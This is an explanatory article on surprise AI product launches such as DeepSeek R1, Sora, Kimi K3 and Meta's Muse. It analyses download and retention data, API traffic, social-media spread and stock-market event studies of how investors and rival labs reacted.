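# Surprise AI releases that win mass adoption, and how markets, labs and governments respond

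## What an adoption shock is, and the main episodes

An adoption shock is a sudden, widely unexpected jump in the use of an AI product, large enough that rivals, investors or governments react to it. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store in January 2025, a week after the company released a new model. Technology shares fell the same day. Similar episodes range from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Muse, an assistant that Meta launched in September 2026. They matter for AI safety because a company that sees a rival gain millions of users in days may rush out its own products with less testing. Whether companies actually do this is a central question in the subject.

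The definition excludes models that top technical rankings but that few people use, steady growth of any size, because it surprises nobody, and fads that draw no reaction from competitors, shareholders or officials. Whether a jump in use was unexpected is hard to establish, because hardly anyone writes down a forecast of an app's downloads beforehand. Observers tend to infer the surprise from the size of the reaction, which risks circular reasoning. They might call an episode a shock because investors sold, then conclude that shocks make investors sell.

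### Models, apps and the rules around them

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, also called parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability available at the time.

A chatbot app is a product built around such a model. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, which compares two Chinese releases, the economist Taboga (2026) lists what a company must add to a model before it has a product to sell: software that prepares the model's input and handles its mistakes, tools such as a web browser, a supply of current information, enough computers to answer everyone, and contractual promises about security and uptime. An app and its model can have confusingly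 similar names. Meta's Muse app, for example, ran on a model called Muse Spark at launch.

People also use models without an app. Through an API, or application programming interface, a developer's software sends text to a model on the provider's computers, and the developer pays by the token. The usual sign of a consumer hit is chart rank, an app's place in a store's download list, which reflects recent downloads rather than continued use. App stores do not record API traffic, so a model can be very popular with programmers and have no chart rank.

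The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. This matters most when the developer is foreign. Someone who uses DeepSeek's app sends text to DeepSeek, but a firm that runs the weights on its own machines does not. Few users can run the models themselves, though. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the other release Taboga studied, has 2.8 trillion, and running either takes expensive chips and specialist staff.

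Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab that has copied a rival's answers may look more capable than it is, which matters when interpreting a surprise release. In February 2026 the US lab Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting about 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot AI has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained Kimi K3 on such data, and Taboga treats the claims as contested.

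He also gives a reason to doubt that copying works well on long tasks. Suppose the copy has a small probability ε of straying from its teacher's path at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it strays at least once in T steps is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T$$

With ε at 1%, the copy has about a 10% chance of leaving the path within ten steps and an 87% chance within two hundred. Once off the path, it faces situations its training examples never covered, so one error leads to more. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on the model's own attempts, has had practice at recovering. Distillation may raise benchmark scores even where it fails to pass on that ability to recover, and those scores are what investors and journalists look at on release day.

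Export controls are government rules that restrict the sale of goods or technology to named countries or firms. Since October 2022, the US has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese AI development, so people can argue that a strong Chinese model shows the controls have failed.

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab develops it further or releases it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one. Some frameworks contain an adjustment clause, which lets the lab relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them. An adoption shock caused by a less careful competitor is close to the situation these clauses are written for.

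### Four surprises that people run together

News coverage tends to call any of these episodes a "DeepSeek moment". The phrase covers at least four kinds of surprise, which may not happen together.

A capability surprise occurs when a model performs better than observers expected of its maker at that date, even if it sets no world record. Kimi K3 ranked first for web design on Arena, a site where people compare the work of two anonymous models and vote. But Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), conceded that the model's overall performance still trailed that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest US models. The surprise was how small the gap had become. *中国开源大模型Kimi K3，干崩了美股半导体* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, quoted the computer scientist Ion Stoica as saying that the industry had estimated Chinese open models to be six to nine months behind the leaders, and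 that the lag was now two to three months. Ji and Pedone's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* likewise said the gap might be closing faster than expected.

A price surprise can involve what a company charges or what it spent on training, and DeepSeek R1 involved both. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview, an early version of R1's closest rival in reasoning. DeepSeek also said the computing used to train R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's older GPT-4. DeepSeek's prices were public, but analysts disputed its training cost figure, which left out earlier research and experiments.

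Kimi K3 is a weaker case than the headlines suggested. Yang (2026), in *Kimi K3 sparks new 'DeepSeek moment,' reshaping AI's winners and losers*, described performance comparable to the leading US models on several tasks "at only a fraction of the cost", and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also reported a price well below that of the US models. That was right per token, but K3 used many more tokens than most models to reach an answer, so the better comparison is the bill for a fixed set of tasks. Running one standard battery of tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 with Grok 4.5, a slightly less capable US model. Taboga concludes that K3 was a near-frontier model at a near-frontier price, which seems fair. On those tests K3 cost 29% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, its nearest strong competitor, a far smaller saving than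 R1's.

An AI product can spread surprisingly fast even when its technology is no surprise, as the underlying model may be months old. The speed of adoption depends on whether the product is free, easy to use and fun to share, and on how hard its maker promotes it.

The last kind of surprise is about origin, meaning the company or country a product comes from. Before R1, few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund. In the Chinese cases, origin is tied to capability because of the chip controls. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that K3's debut challenged the view that the controls would hold Chinese AI back. This kind of surprise should wear off, though, because by July 2026 anyone following the industry had had eighteen months to get used to strong Chinese models.

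The distinction matters because each of the four should worry different people. Cheap training is bad news for a chipmaker if it means customers will buy fewer chips. A foreign app that holds citizens' conversations concerns a privacy regulator, whatever the model cost to train. A rival lab may worry most about a competitor's lead in capability or about losing users.

### The episodes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. It was a conversational version of systems that OpenAI already sold to developers through its API, so specialists considered it a modest technical step, although the public saw it as new. ChatGPT had no phone app, and therefore no app store ranking, until May 2023. Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

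DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights and a licence that allowed free reuse. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning and, unusually for the time, showed users the reasoning behind its answers. A week later, on the morning of Monday 27 January, the DeepSeek app displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and shares in chip companies dropped sharply (Aspan, 2025, *U.S. stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*). Taboga notes that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated.

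On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Within days people had filled social networks with photographs redrawn in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and OpenAI delayed the feature for non-paying users because demand was so high. Because many people already had the app, the feature's effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's ordinary growth.

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025. Users could describe a scene to get a short video with sound, and scroll through a feed of other people's clips. The app ran only on iPhones in the United States and Canada and required an invitation, yet it topped the US App Store within days. An earlier Sora video model, which OpenAI opened to the public in December 2024, had drawn much less attention. The social feed and the option for users to put themselves and their friends into clips probably contributed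 as much to the app's popularity as the better model did.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Some business reports give the date as 17 July, the first trading day in Asia after the evening launch. K3 was available immediately in Moonshot's products and through its API, but the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. The "open" model that alarmed investors was therefore available only as an online service at launch.

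About 48 hours after releasing K3, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because demand was close to the limit of its computers. Such a pause depends as much on how many computers a company has as on how many people want the product. Taboga dates the market reaction to 15–17 July, so it was over before Moonshot announced the pause. Investors were responding to benchmark scores, a price list and the memory of DeepSeek. K3 is a borderline adoption shock, but it belongs in the comparison because investors and commentators treated it as a second DeepSeek, and because it shows what happens when most of the surprise is in the model and little of it in an app.

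Muse is the opposite borderline case. Meta announced it on 8 September 2026 as a personal agent, an assistant that carries out tasks by itself. According to Meta (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and book travel, and it checks with the user before it sends an email or buys something. The product was no surprise. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described a project long in development that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already promoted in a public manifesto. Ten days after the announcement, Hall (2026) reported in *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app* that Muse had taken first place on the US chart of free iPhone apps.

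Advertising probably explains a good part of that climb. *仅用22天：Meta Muse超越ChatGPT，成美国下载量破500万次最快AI应用* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower that Meta stepped up its promotion of Muse on 16 September, two days before Hall's report. Over the following fortnight, Muse took as much as half of the advertising that Meta devotes to its own products. Few companies own platforms like Facebook and Instagram on which to do the same. The timing does not prove that the advertisements caused the climb, since the app also had word of mouth, but the advertising makes Muse's chart rank weaker evidence of spontaneous demand than DeepSeek's. Other companies did react to Muse. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon had blocked it from its website.

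The table grades each episode on the four surprises. The grades are judgements, and someone who expected more or less of a company would grade a few episodes differently. "Foreign" means from outside the United States, where most of the affected shares trade and the app-store rankings apply.

| Episode | Capability | Price | Speed of uptake | Origin | Foreign maker? | Consumer hit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
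| ChatGPT, Nov. 2022 | Large for the public, modest for specialists | Some: free to use | Large | Some: a small lab, not Google | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, Jan. 2025 | Large | Very large | Large | Large | Yes (China) | Yes |
| OpenAI's image generator, Mar. 2025 | Moderate | None | Large | None | No | Yes, inside ChatGPT |
| Sora app, autumn 2025 | Moderate | None | Large | None | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Large | Small | Moderate: demand neared capacity | Moderate | Yes (China) | Not mainly |
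| Muse, Sept. 2026 | Small | None | Large, with heavy advertising | None | No | Yes |

R1 is the only episode in which all four surprises were large, which makes it the most famous case but a poor one for isolating causes. A government that banned the DeepSeek app might have been responding to its Chinese ownership, its number of users, or both. Comparing episodes helps a little, because Muse and Sora had quick uptake without a foreign maker, while K3 had a foreign maker but no chart-topping app. But only two episodes involved foreign makers, and much else in politics and markets changed in the eighteen months between them. The list is also biased because it includes only releases that people noticed. A fair test would compare them with strong releases that drew little attention.

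### Four effects to test

The claim that adoption shocks speed up deployment at the expense of caution depends on several smaller claims about how people respond. Investors may revalue AI companies and their suppliers, which changes the pressure on managers and the money available to them. Governments may restrict the foreign product, or tighten or loosen controls on chips. Rival labs may bring their releases forward. Labs may also shorten safety tests, relax safeguards or invoke an adjustment clause.

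Each of these needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the event. This estimate is hardest to make for release dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, but nobody builds such a model in a few days, so K3 could at most have changed when Anthropic released a model it already had. Taboga finds no public evidence that US labs hold finished models in reserve for such occasions.

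Release dates and safety practice also need to be assessed separately, although people often treat an early launch as proof of carelessness. A lab that has finished its safety tests and is waiting for a marketing date can launch two weeks early without being any less careful. Another lab might drop a test to meet its planned date, and the change would show up only in its safety documents and test records, if the lab published them.

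## Download and usage data: how fast people came and whether they stayed

Most accounts of sudden mass adoption start with an app's rank on Apple's chart of free iPhone apps, because Apple publishes the chart but not download numbers. Judging whether people kept using the app requires other data, most of it estimated by outside firms.

### What first place measures

Apple keeps its ranking formula secret, but rank closely follows how many people downloaded an app over the last day or few days. The number of people using the app depends on a much longer history. If D(s) is the number of downloads on day s, and R(k) is retention, the share of newcomers who still use the app k days after installing it, then the number of users on day t is roughly

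$$A(t) = \sum_{s \le t} D(s)\,R(t-s)$$

Chart rank depends on the last few values of D, not on R. Two apps with equal downloads get about the same rank even if one keeps half of its new users and the other keeps a fifth. An app that nearly everyone already has may fall in the chart while its use keeps growing, so an app that "overtakes ChatGPT" has not necessarily taken any users from ChatGPT.

Focus Friend, a timer that helps people concentrate, passed ChatGPT on the US chart in August 2025. *The App That Dethroned ChatGPT Isn't What You'd Expect* (Ariel, 2025) attributes its success to promotion, mostly on TikTok, by the YouTube celebrity Hank Green and his brother John. The app drew about 1.4 million downloads in its first week. Two weeks in, it had dropped to 48th in the US App Store, and by early September it had left the combined chart. Its total by then was 1.9 million devices, almost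 three quarters of them from the first week.

Those numbers show that the burst of downloads ended, but not that people stopped using the app. Someone who installed the timer in August and used it every day would add nothing to September's downloads. An app's download rank is therefore weak evidence of whether people keep using it.

It can also take surprisingly few downloads to get near the top. *Meta's Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* (Sunil, 2026) reported that Muse reached second place within days on about 83,000 downloads, while its Android version stood 338th in Google Play's productivity category. When Meta released the Muse Spark model in April 2026, its older Meta AI app rose 52 places overnight into the top five. The app had about 46,000 US iPhone downloads that day, up 87% (Index.vn, 2026), so about 21,000 extra downloads were enough for that rise. Threads,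 Meta's 2023 rival to Twitter, drew 4.3 million US downloads on its launch day, so apps in the top two places can differ about fiftyfold in downloads.

### How outsiders estimate downloads

Firms such as Sensor Tower, Appfigures and Apptopia sell estimates of the numbers that the stores keep private. They don't publish their full methods, but the usual approach starts with developers who share their true download counts, often in return for free analytics. The firm matches those counts to each app's public rank r and fits a curve, typically something like

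$$D \approx c\,r^{-a}$$

where c and a vary with the country, the store and the date. It can then read off the downloads of an app whose developer shares nothing. This should work well for ordinary apps in the middle of the chart and worst at the very top during a shock, where first place might mean 50,000 downloads or several million. Retention and daily use are harder still, and estimates of them usually come from panels of people who let a firm observe their phones.

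Estimates for the ChatGPT app's debut in May 2023, on US iPhones only, give a rough idea of the error in download figures. *ChatGPT Breezes Past a Quarter Million Dollars Within Days of Launch* (Ariel, 2023) reported Appfigures' estimate of 779,000 phones in the first week. Business of Apps reported an estimate of 500,000 in six days from another firm, data.ai. At the same pace, seven days would make about 583,000, so Appfigures' estimate was a third higher. An error of that size barely matters when one app is several times as popular as another, but it does matter for claims that one launch beat another by 20% or 30%, unless a single firm measured both in the same way.

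The estimates also miss most Chinese phones, because Google Play does not operate in mainland China and the firms do not cover the domestic stores that Android users rely on there. This affects any count of DeepSeek's users.

### DeepSeek after the rush

DeepSeek's app had about a million downloads on Friday 24 January 2025 and 2.6 million by Monday morning, according to Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* (2025). It took about two days to climb from 31st in the US App Store to first, on Sunday 26 January, and it also led the free iPhone chart in 51 other countries. China accounted for 23% of its downloads, the United States for 15% and Egypt for 6%. The Chinese share is almost certainly too low because the data leave out China's Android stores.

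The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ranks consumer AI products about twice a year by web visits and monthly mobile users. The firm's 2025 report, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, cites DeepSeek's own figures of one million users after 14 days and ten million after 20. ChatGPT took 5 days to reach one million and 40 to reach ten million. DeepSeek had some advantage in this comparison because the public already knew what a chatbot was by 2025. By February, DeepSeek's mobile audience was 15% the size of ChatGPT's, and its users were slightly more active than those of Claude or Perplexity, an AI search app.

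DeepSeek declined within months. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025), the August edition of the same ranking, found it 22% below its peak on mobile and more than 40% below its February peak on the web. Several governments had restricted the app by then, so part of the decline may reflect those restrictions rather than users' preferences.

The mix of countries using DeepSeek also changed. In January 2025 China supplied 21% of its use, the United States 9% and India 8%. In the March 2026 edition, Digital Today reported, most web traffic came from China (33.5%), Russia (7.1%) and the United States (6.6%). TBPN Digest's *Andreessen Horowitz's Olivia Moore on top 100 consumer AI apps* (2026), a summary of an interview with the ranking's author, said that DeepSeek had collapsed in the US. The US share fell only from 9% to 6.6%, but total traffic had fallen too. If web traffic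 was still 40% below its peak, US visits had fallen by more than half.

I would not treat this as the end of the story, though, because ChatGPT's early record also looked poor for a while.

ChatGPT's monthly web visits hardly grew between March 2023 and April 2024, after the novelty had worn off, and growth resumed as OpenAI added better models and features. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT had a billion monthly app users by 2026. DeepSeek declined rather than just stalling as ChatGPT had, but it still finished 2025 as the third most downloaded AI app across Apple's and Google's stores, behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

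There is also no sign that the shock shrank ChatGPT's audience. According to a16z, ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 400 million in mid-February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek took first place. Any rival that hurried out a product that month was reacting to DeepSeek's rapid growth or to press coverage, while ChatGPT was still growing fast.

### OpenAI's image generator and Sora

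The image generator that OpenAI released in March 2025 was a feature of ChatGPT, so it had no downloads of its own. The best-known numbers came from OpenAI's executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said on 31 March that ChatGPT had gained a million users in an hour. Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images in the first week.

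ChatGPT had already been adding more than a million weekly users a day for the previous six months, and its monthly mobile audience had been growing by 5% to 15% a month. Most of the 130 million were probably existing users trying something new.

Sora had its own app, so its uptake is easier to see. Bill Peebles, who led the project, said that it passed a million downloads in under five days, even though new users needed an invitation. TBPN Digest reported second-hand that it had 3 million daily users worldwide in March 2026, a respectable number for an app five months old. Later that month OpenAI announced that it would close the app. Generating video takes far more computing than generating text, so a company may decide that a video app costs too much to run even while millions of people use it.

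### Muse against ChatGPT

Muse began slowly for a Meta product. It had 83,000 US iPhone downloads over its first few days, fewer than the 108,000 the Meta AI app had on its debut. Downloads rose 73% on 16 September 2026, the day Meta stepped up its advertising, according to IT之家. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse passed five million US downloads on 30 September, 22 days after launch. The ChatGPT app took 56 days to reach that total, xAI's Grok took 103 and Claude took 492.

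Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, noted that only 23 apps had ever passed five million downloads in their first 22 days. All but three were games. The exceptions, Disney+, HBO Max and Threads, drew between 14 and 20 million each, so Muse was very fast for an AI app but well behind the largest entertainment and social launches.

The comparison with ChatGPT is less fair than it looks because ChatGPT's app arrived six months after its website, when many interested people already used the service in a browser. The app also launched only on iPhones, while Muse launched on iPhones and Android together. *Meta's Muse Hits #1 in Canada, Outpaces ChatGPT's Early Downloads* (Quintet, 2026) gives a closer comparison from Apptopia, which counted only iPhone downloads in the US and Canada.

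| Measure | Muse | ChatGPT app | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to 5 million US downloads | 22 | 56 | Sensor Tower |
| US downloads in the first 40 days | 10.2 million | 3.7 million | Sensor Tower |
| iPhone downloads, US and Canada, first 12 days | 1.8 million | 1.3 million | Apptopia |
| Daily US mobile users after 12 days | 642,000 | 231,000 | Apptopia |

On the matched measure, Muse's lead shrinks to about 40%. ChatGPT may even have been ahead outside the US, since it had about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days, according to 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026).

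Besides the advertising, Muse could draw on Meta's existing audience. Apptopia found that more than 95% of Muse's users also used Facebook. Meta also promoted Muse more heavily after the first weeks. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cited Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse's share of Meta's advertising spending rose from 23% in September to 39% in the first part of October.

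Early on, 30% of new US users were still using Muse after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. 金融界's *机构：过去30天Muse全球日均下载量接近翻倍，全球覆盖超7亿用户* (2026) reported that by 4 December Muse's figures had risen to 45% and 37%, close to Facebook's 43% and 38%. This is good evidence that Muse was not just a fad, though fourteen days is a short period for judging retention. Muse had also entered six more countries since September, so the increase may reflect a different mix of users as well as a better product.

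According to the same report, daily downloads had nearly doubled, from about 260,000 in the first month to 510,000 in the latest. About 70% of the recent downloads came from outside the US, which leaves roughly 150,000 a day in the US. US downloads had therefore fallen by around 40%, and the growth came from new countries.

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported, from Meta's internal data, that over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and over 4 million used it in some way. These figures are weak evidence for Hutchinson's view that Muse was keeping people's interest, because most of those people had installed the app within the previous few weeks. They are more useful as a check on the outside estimates, and they fit an app with about five million downloads.

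### Attention as an epidemic

Download and retention data don't show how news of a product spreads. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) studied how news of DeepSeek spread on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The study used starter packs, which are lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers, to assemble six AI-related communities, from researchers to anti-AI activists, and eleven groups from academic disciplines. It mapped who followed whom and searched members' posts from 1 January to 1 March 2025 for DeepSeek's name.

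Their model borrows from epidemiology. Each user i has a probability S of not yet having joined the discussion, I of being active in it and R of having dropped out. A user counts as active for 24 hours after a post about DeepSeek. The probabilities change as

$$\frac{dS_i}{dt} = -\beta S_i e_i - \mu S_i, \qquad \frac{dI_i}{dt} = \beta S_i e_i + \mu S_i - \gamma I_i, \qquad \frac{dR_i}{dt} = \gamma I_i$$

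Here e is the expected number of active accounts that the user follows, β is the rate at which each of them draws the user in, μ is the rate at which people join because of outside news, and γ is the rate at which they stop. Huynh and colleagues estimated μ and γ directly from the posts and fitted only β. They then computed

$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\lambda_{\max}(A)$$

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the follow network A, a measure of how strongly its shape amplifies spreading. Above 1, the discussion can grow through the network alone, and below 1 it needs outside news to keep going.

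Groups that reacted strongly to the news about DeepSeek did not reliably show strong spreading, as measured by R₀. Pro-AI and anti-AI activists both joined the discussion at about 110 times their usual rate on the day of the news, but R₀ at the peak was 1.81 for pro-AI activists and 1.08 for anti-AI activists. Economists joined at 342 times their usual rate, with an R₀ of only 1.03. Across the eleven groups with enough data, R₀ ranged from 0.74 to 1.81. The large multiples partly reflect low baselines. For example, sociologists and anthropologists joined at 505 times their usual rate, but only 2.7% of them posted about DeepSeek at all.

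Soon after R1's release on 20 January, groups close to the technology, such as AI researchers and computer scientists, posted slightly more. Most other groups stayed quiet until 27 January, the day of the share sell-off. The week's delay before wide public attention suggests that the model's technical quality alone did not set off the rush.

The estimate of how much discussion came from news and how much spread between users is less reliable. Huynh and colleagues allowed for extra outside influence only on 27 January, but discussion peaked between 1.3 and 2.9 days after the start of that day. Their model would therefore count the effect of press coverage on the 28th and 29th as spread between users. The sample also leans towards prominent accounts, and people who post about DeepSeek may never have opened the app.

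Their longer series, to August 2026, shows DeepSeek posts reaching the highest peak of any model family and then dropping to a low, flat level. Claude's app reached first place in the US App Store at the end of February 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, so its climb came just after a political event rather than a surprise release. Bluesky posts about Claude were already rising before the dispute, which added a spike, and they stayed high afterward.

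BusinessGhana's *Meta AI app climbs to No 5 on the App Store* still listed Claude second in April, and Sensor Tower later put Claude's monthly users 640% above the previous year's. The dispute probably explains when Claude reached first place better than it explains the growth.

### What programmers switched to

App charts miss API traffic, which Taboga estimated in weekly tokens using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to models from many companies. He defined the four leading US labs as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only their closed models.

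| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models (trillion tokens) | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The labs' traffic grew almost fortyfold while all other traffic grew more than two hundredfold. But the labs' share barely moved in the year after DeepSeek R1, then fell steeply in the first half of 2026. Kimi K3 came out only four days before the last of these weeks, so it can't explain much of that fall. More likely, programmers moved gradually to a range of cheaper models, and neither release was the turning point.

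OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because they chose a service that makes switching easy. Its figures leave out ChatGPT and other consumer apps, companies that buy directly from a lab, and anyone who runs open weights on their own machines. Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model or how many tasks they give it. K3 used about 130 million output tokens on a standard set of tests where the median model used 63 million, so a wordier model can show twice the usage for the same work. Some businesses did switch, however. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

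### Capacity as a brake

Each new user takes up computing time, so demand can exceed a company's computing capacity. On 27 January 2025, the day of peak attention, DeepSeek limited registrations from outside China and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. A surge of real users would overload the same servers as an attack, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. People could still download the app even if they couldn't open an account, so download counts for those days overstate the number of new users, and user counts understate demand.

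Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions after K3 is a clearer case because the company itself attributed it to demand. Taboga takes this as proof that being able to publish a strong model doesn't mean being able to run a service at scale. K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared, at 33 tokens a second against 73 for Claude Fable 5. That may be another sign of scarce hardware, although the model's size would also slow it down.

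American companies hit the same limit. During the 2025 image craze, Altman said demand was overloading OpenAI's chips, and the company temporarily restricted how many images people could make. These limits slowed adoption because of a shortage of computing capacity, not caution. Such shortages also constrain rivals, since a lab that wants to answer a surprise release by launching early needs enough spare capacity to serve its new users.

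## Stock-market studies: what investors took the news to mean

Unlike download counts, share prices can help show what a surprise release means for other companies' profits, because investors lose money when they misjudge it. On 27 January 2025, with DeepSeek's app at the top of the US App Store, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value. According to Reuters (2025), that was more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company, which Nvidia had set in September 2024.

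Investors might have been reacting to cheap training, Chinese competition, each other's selling or something unrelated, and the size of the fall doesn't show which. Economists have a standard method for narrowing this down, though using it takes more judgement than you might expect from its formulas.

### How an event study works

Shares often fall because the whole market is falling. An event study estimates how much of a share's movement remains after allowing for the market's movement. MacKinlay (1997), who wrote the standard survey of the method, assumes that investors are rational and that prices therefore reflect news at once.

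A researcher picks an event window, the days on which the news could have moved the price, and an earlier estimation window, which shows how the share normally behaves. Over the estimation window, the researcher fits a line called the market model:

$$R_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here R with subscript i is the return of share i on day t, and R with subscript m is the return of a broad market index. Beta (β) measures how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha (α) is its average return on days when the market is flat, and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The abnormal return on a day in the event window is the actual return minus the return that the line predicts:

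$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of these daily figures over the window.

EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* explains that the estimation window and the event window must not overlap, because the event's own returns would distort the estimate of normal behaviour. The length of the estimation window matters little once it exceeds about 100 days. The length of the event window is harder to choose, because a long window catches leaks and slow reactions but also more unrelated news.

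Even a well-measured abnormal return only describes how a share moved relative to a benchmark. To call it the effect of an event, a researcher must also assume that nothing else moved the share relative to that benchmark in those days. Most event studies pool many firms whose events fall on different dates, such as merger announcements, so that unrelated news tends to average out. A release like DeepSeek R1 has the same date for every firm, so adding more companies to the sample doesn't remove the effect of that week's other news, which reached all of them too.

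### Nvidia on 27 January 2025

Nvidia's shares fell 17.0% that Monday, and the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.5%. Suppose Nvidia's beta was 2 and its alpha was zero. Then

$$AR = -17.0\% - (0 + 2 \times (-1.5\%)) = -14.0\%$$

On that estimate, roughly $490 billion of the $590 billion loss was abnormal. A different beta changes the answer only slightly:

| Assumed beta | Expected return | Abnormal return |
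|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5% | −15.5% |
| 1.5 | −2.25% | −14.75% |
| 2 | −3.0% | −14.0% |
| 2.5 | −3.75% | −13.25% |
| 3 | −4.5% | −12.5% |

Nvidia would have needed a beta above 11 for the market's fall to account for all of its own.

The choice of index affects Nvidia's abnormal return more than beta does, because Nvidia was one of the largest companies in the S&P 500. The index's members were worth a little over $50 trillion, so Nvidia's loss alone took about 1.1 percentage points off it. The rest of the index fell by something like 0.4%, although the Milwaukee Independent reported that most US shares rose that day. Measured against that smaller fall, Nvidia's abnormal return is nearer −16%.

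The moves in other shares fit a fear that AI would need less hardware than investors had assumed. NBC Connecticut reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell 17.4%, while Microsoft lost only 2.1%. Deutsche Bank noted that utilities slumped and that industrial companies fell by 1.3% in the US and 2.2% in Europe, while global financial shares rose 0.6%. An electricity company has a larger stake in how many data centres its customers build than in whose chatbot is best.

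### What the two companies charged, and what they said they had spent

Training costs lay behind that fear. Taboga compares the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training R1's base model with outside estimates of $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. A later paper reported that the reinforcement-learning stage that turned the base model into R1 cost about $294,000, but investors didn't have that number in January.

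Analysts immediately disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost. Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird objected that it couldn't validly be compared with the cost of models built from scratch, because DeepSeek had built on existing research (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Others disputed which chips DeepSeek had used. R1's price was harder to dismiss because the model's weights were public, so other companies could rent machines, run the model and compete to offer it cheaply.

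The table shows list prices in dollars per million tokens. For the 2026 models, it also shows the cost of running the Intelligence Index, a standard set of tests from the firm Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Input price | Output price | Cost of the test battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January 2025** | | | |
| DeepSeek R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | |
| OpenAI o1-preview | $15.00 | $60.00 | |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10.00 | |
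| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.00 | $15.00 | |
| **July 2026** | | | |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

K3's list price was the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet eighteen months earlier. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) put its blended price, which combines input and output, at $2.30 per million tokens, a record for a Chinese model. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $0.90 on the same measure. Moonshot made no claim of cheap training comparable to DeepSeek's. An analyst told Ji and Pedone that running K3 well took Nvidia systems costing $4 million to $6 million per rack, which made the model a reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

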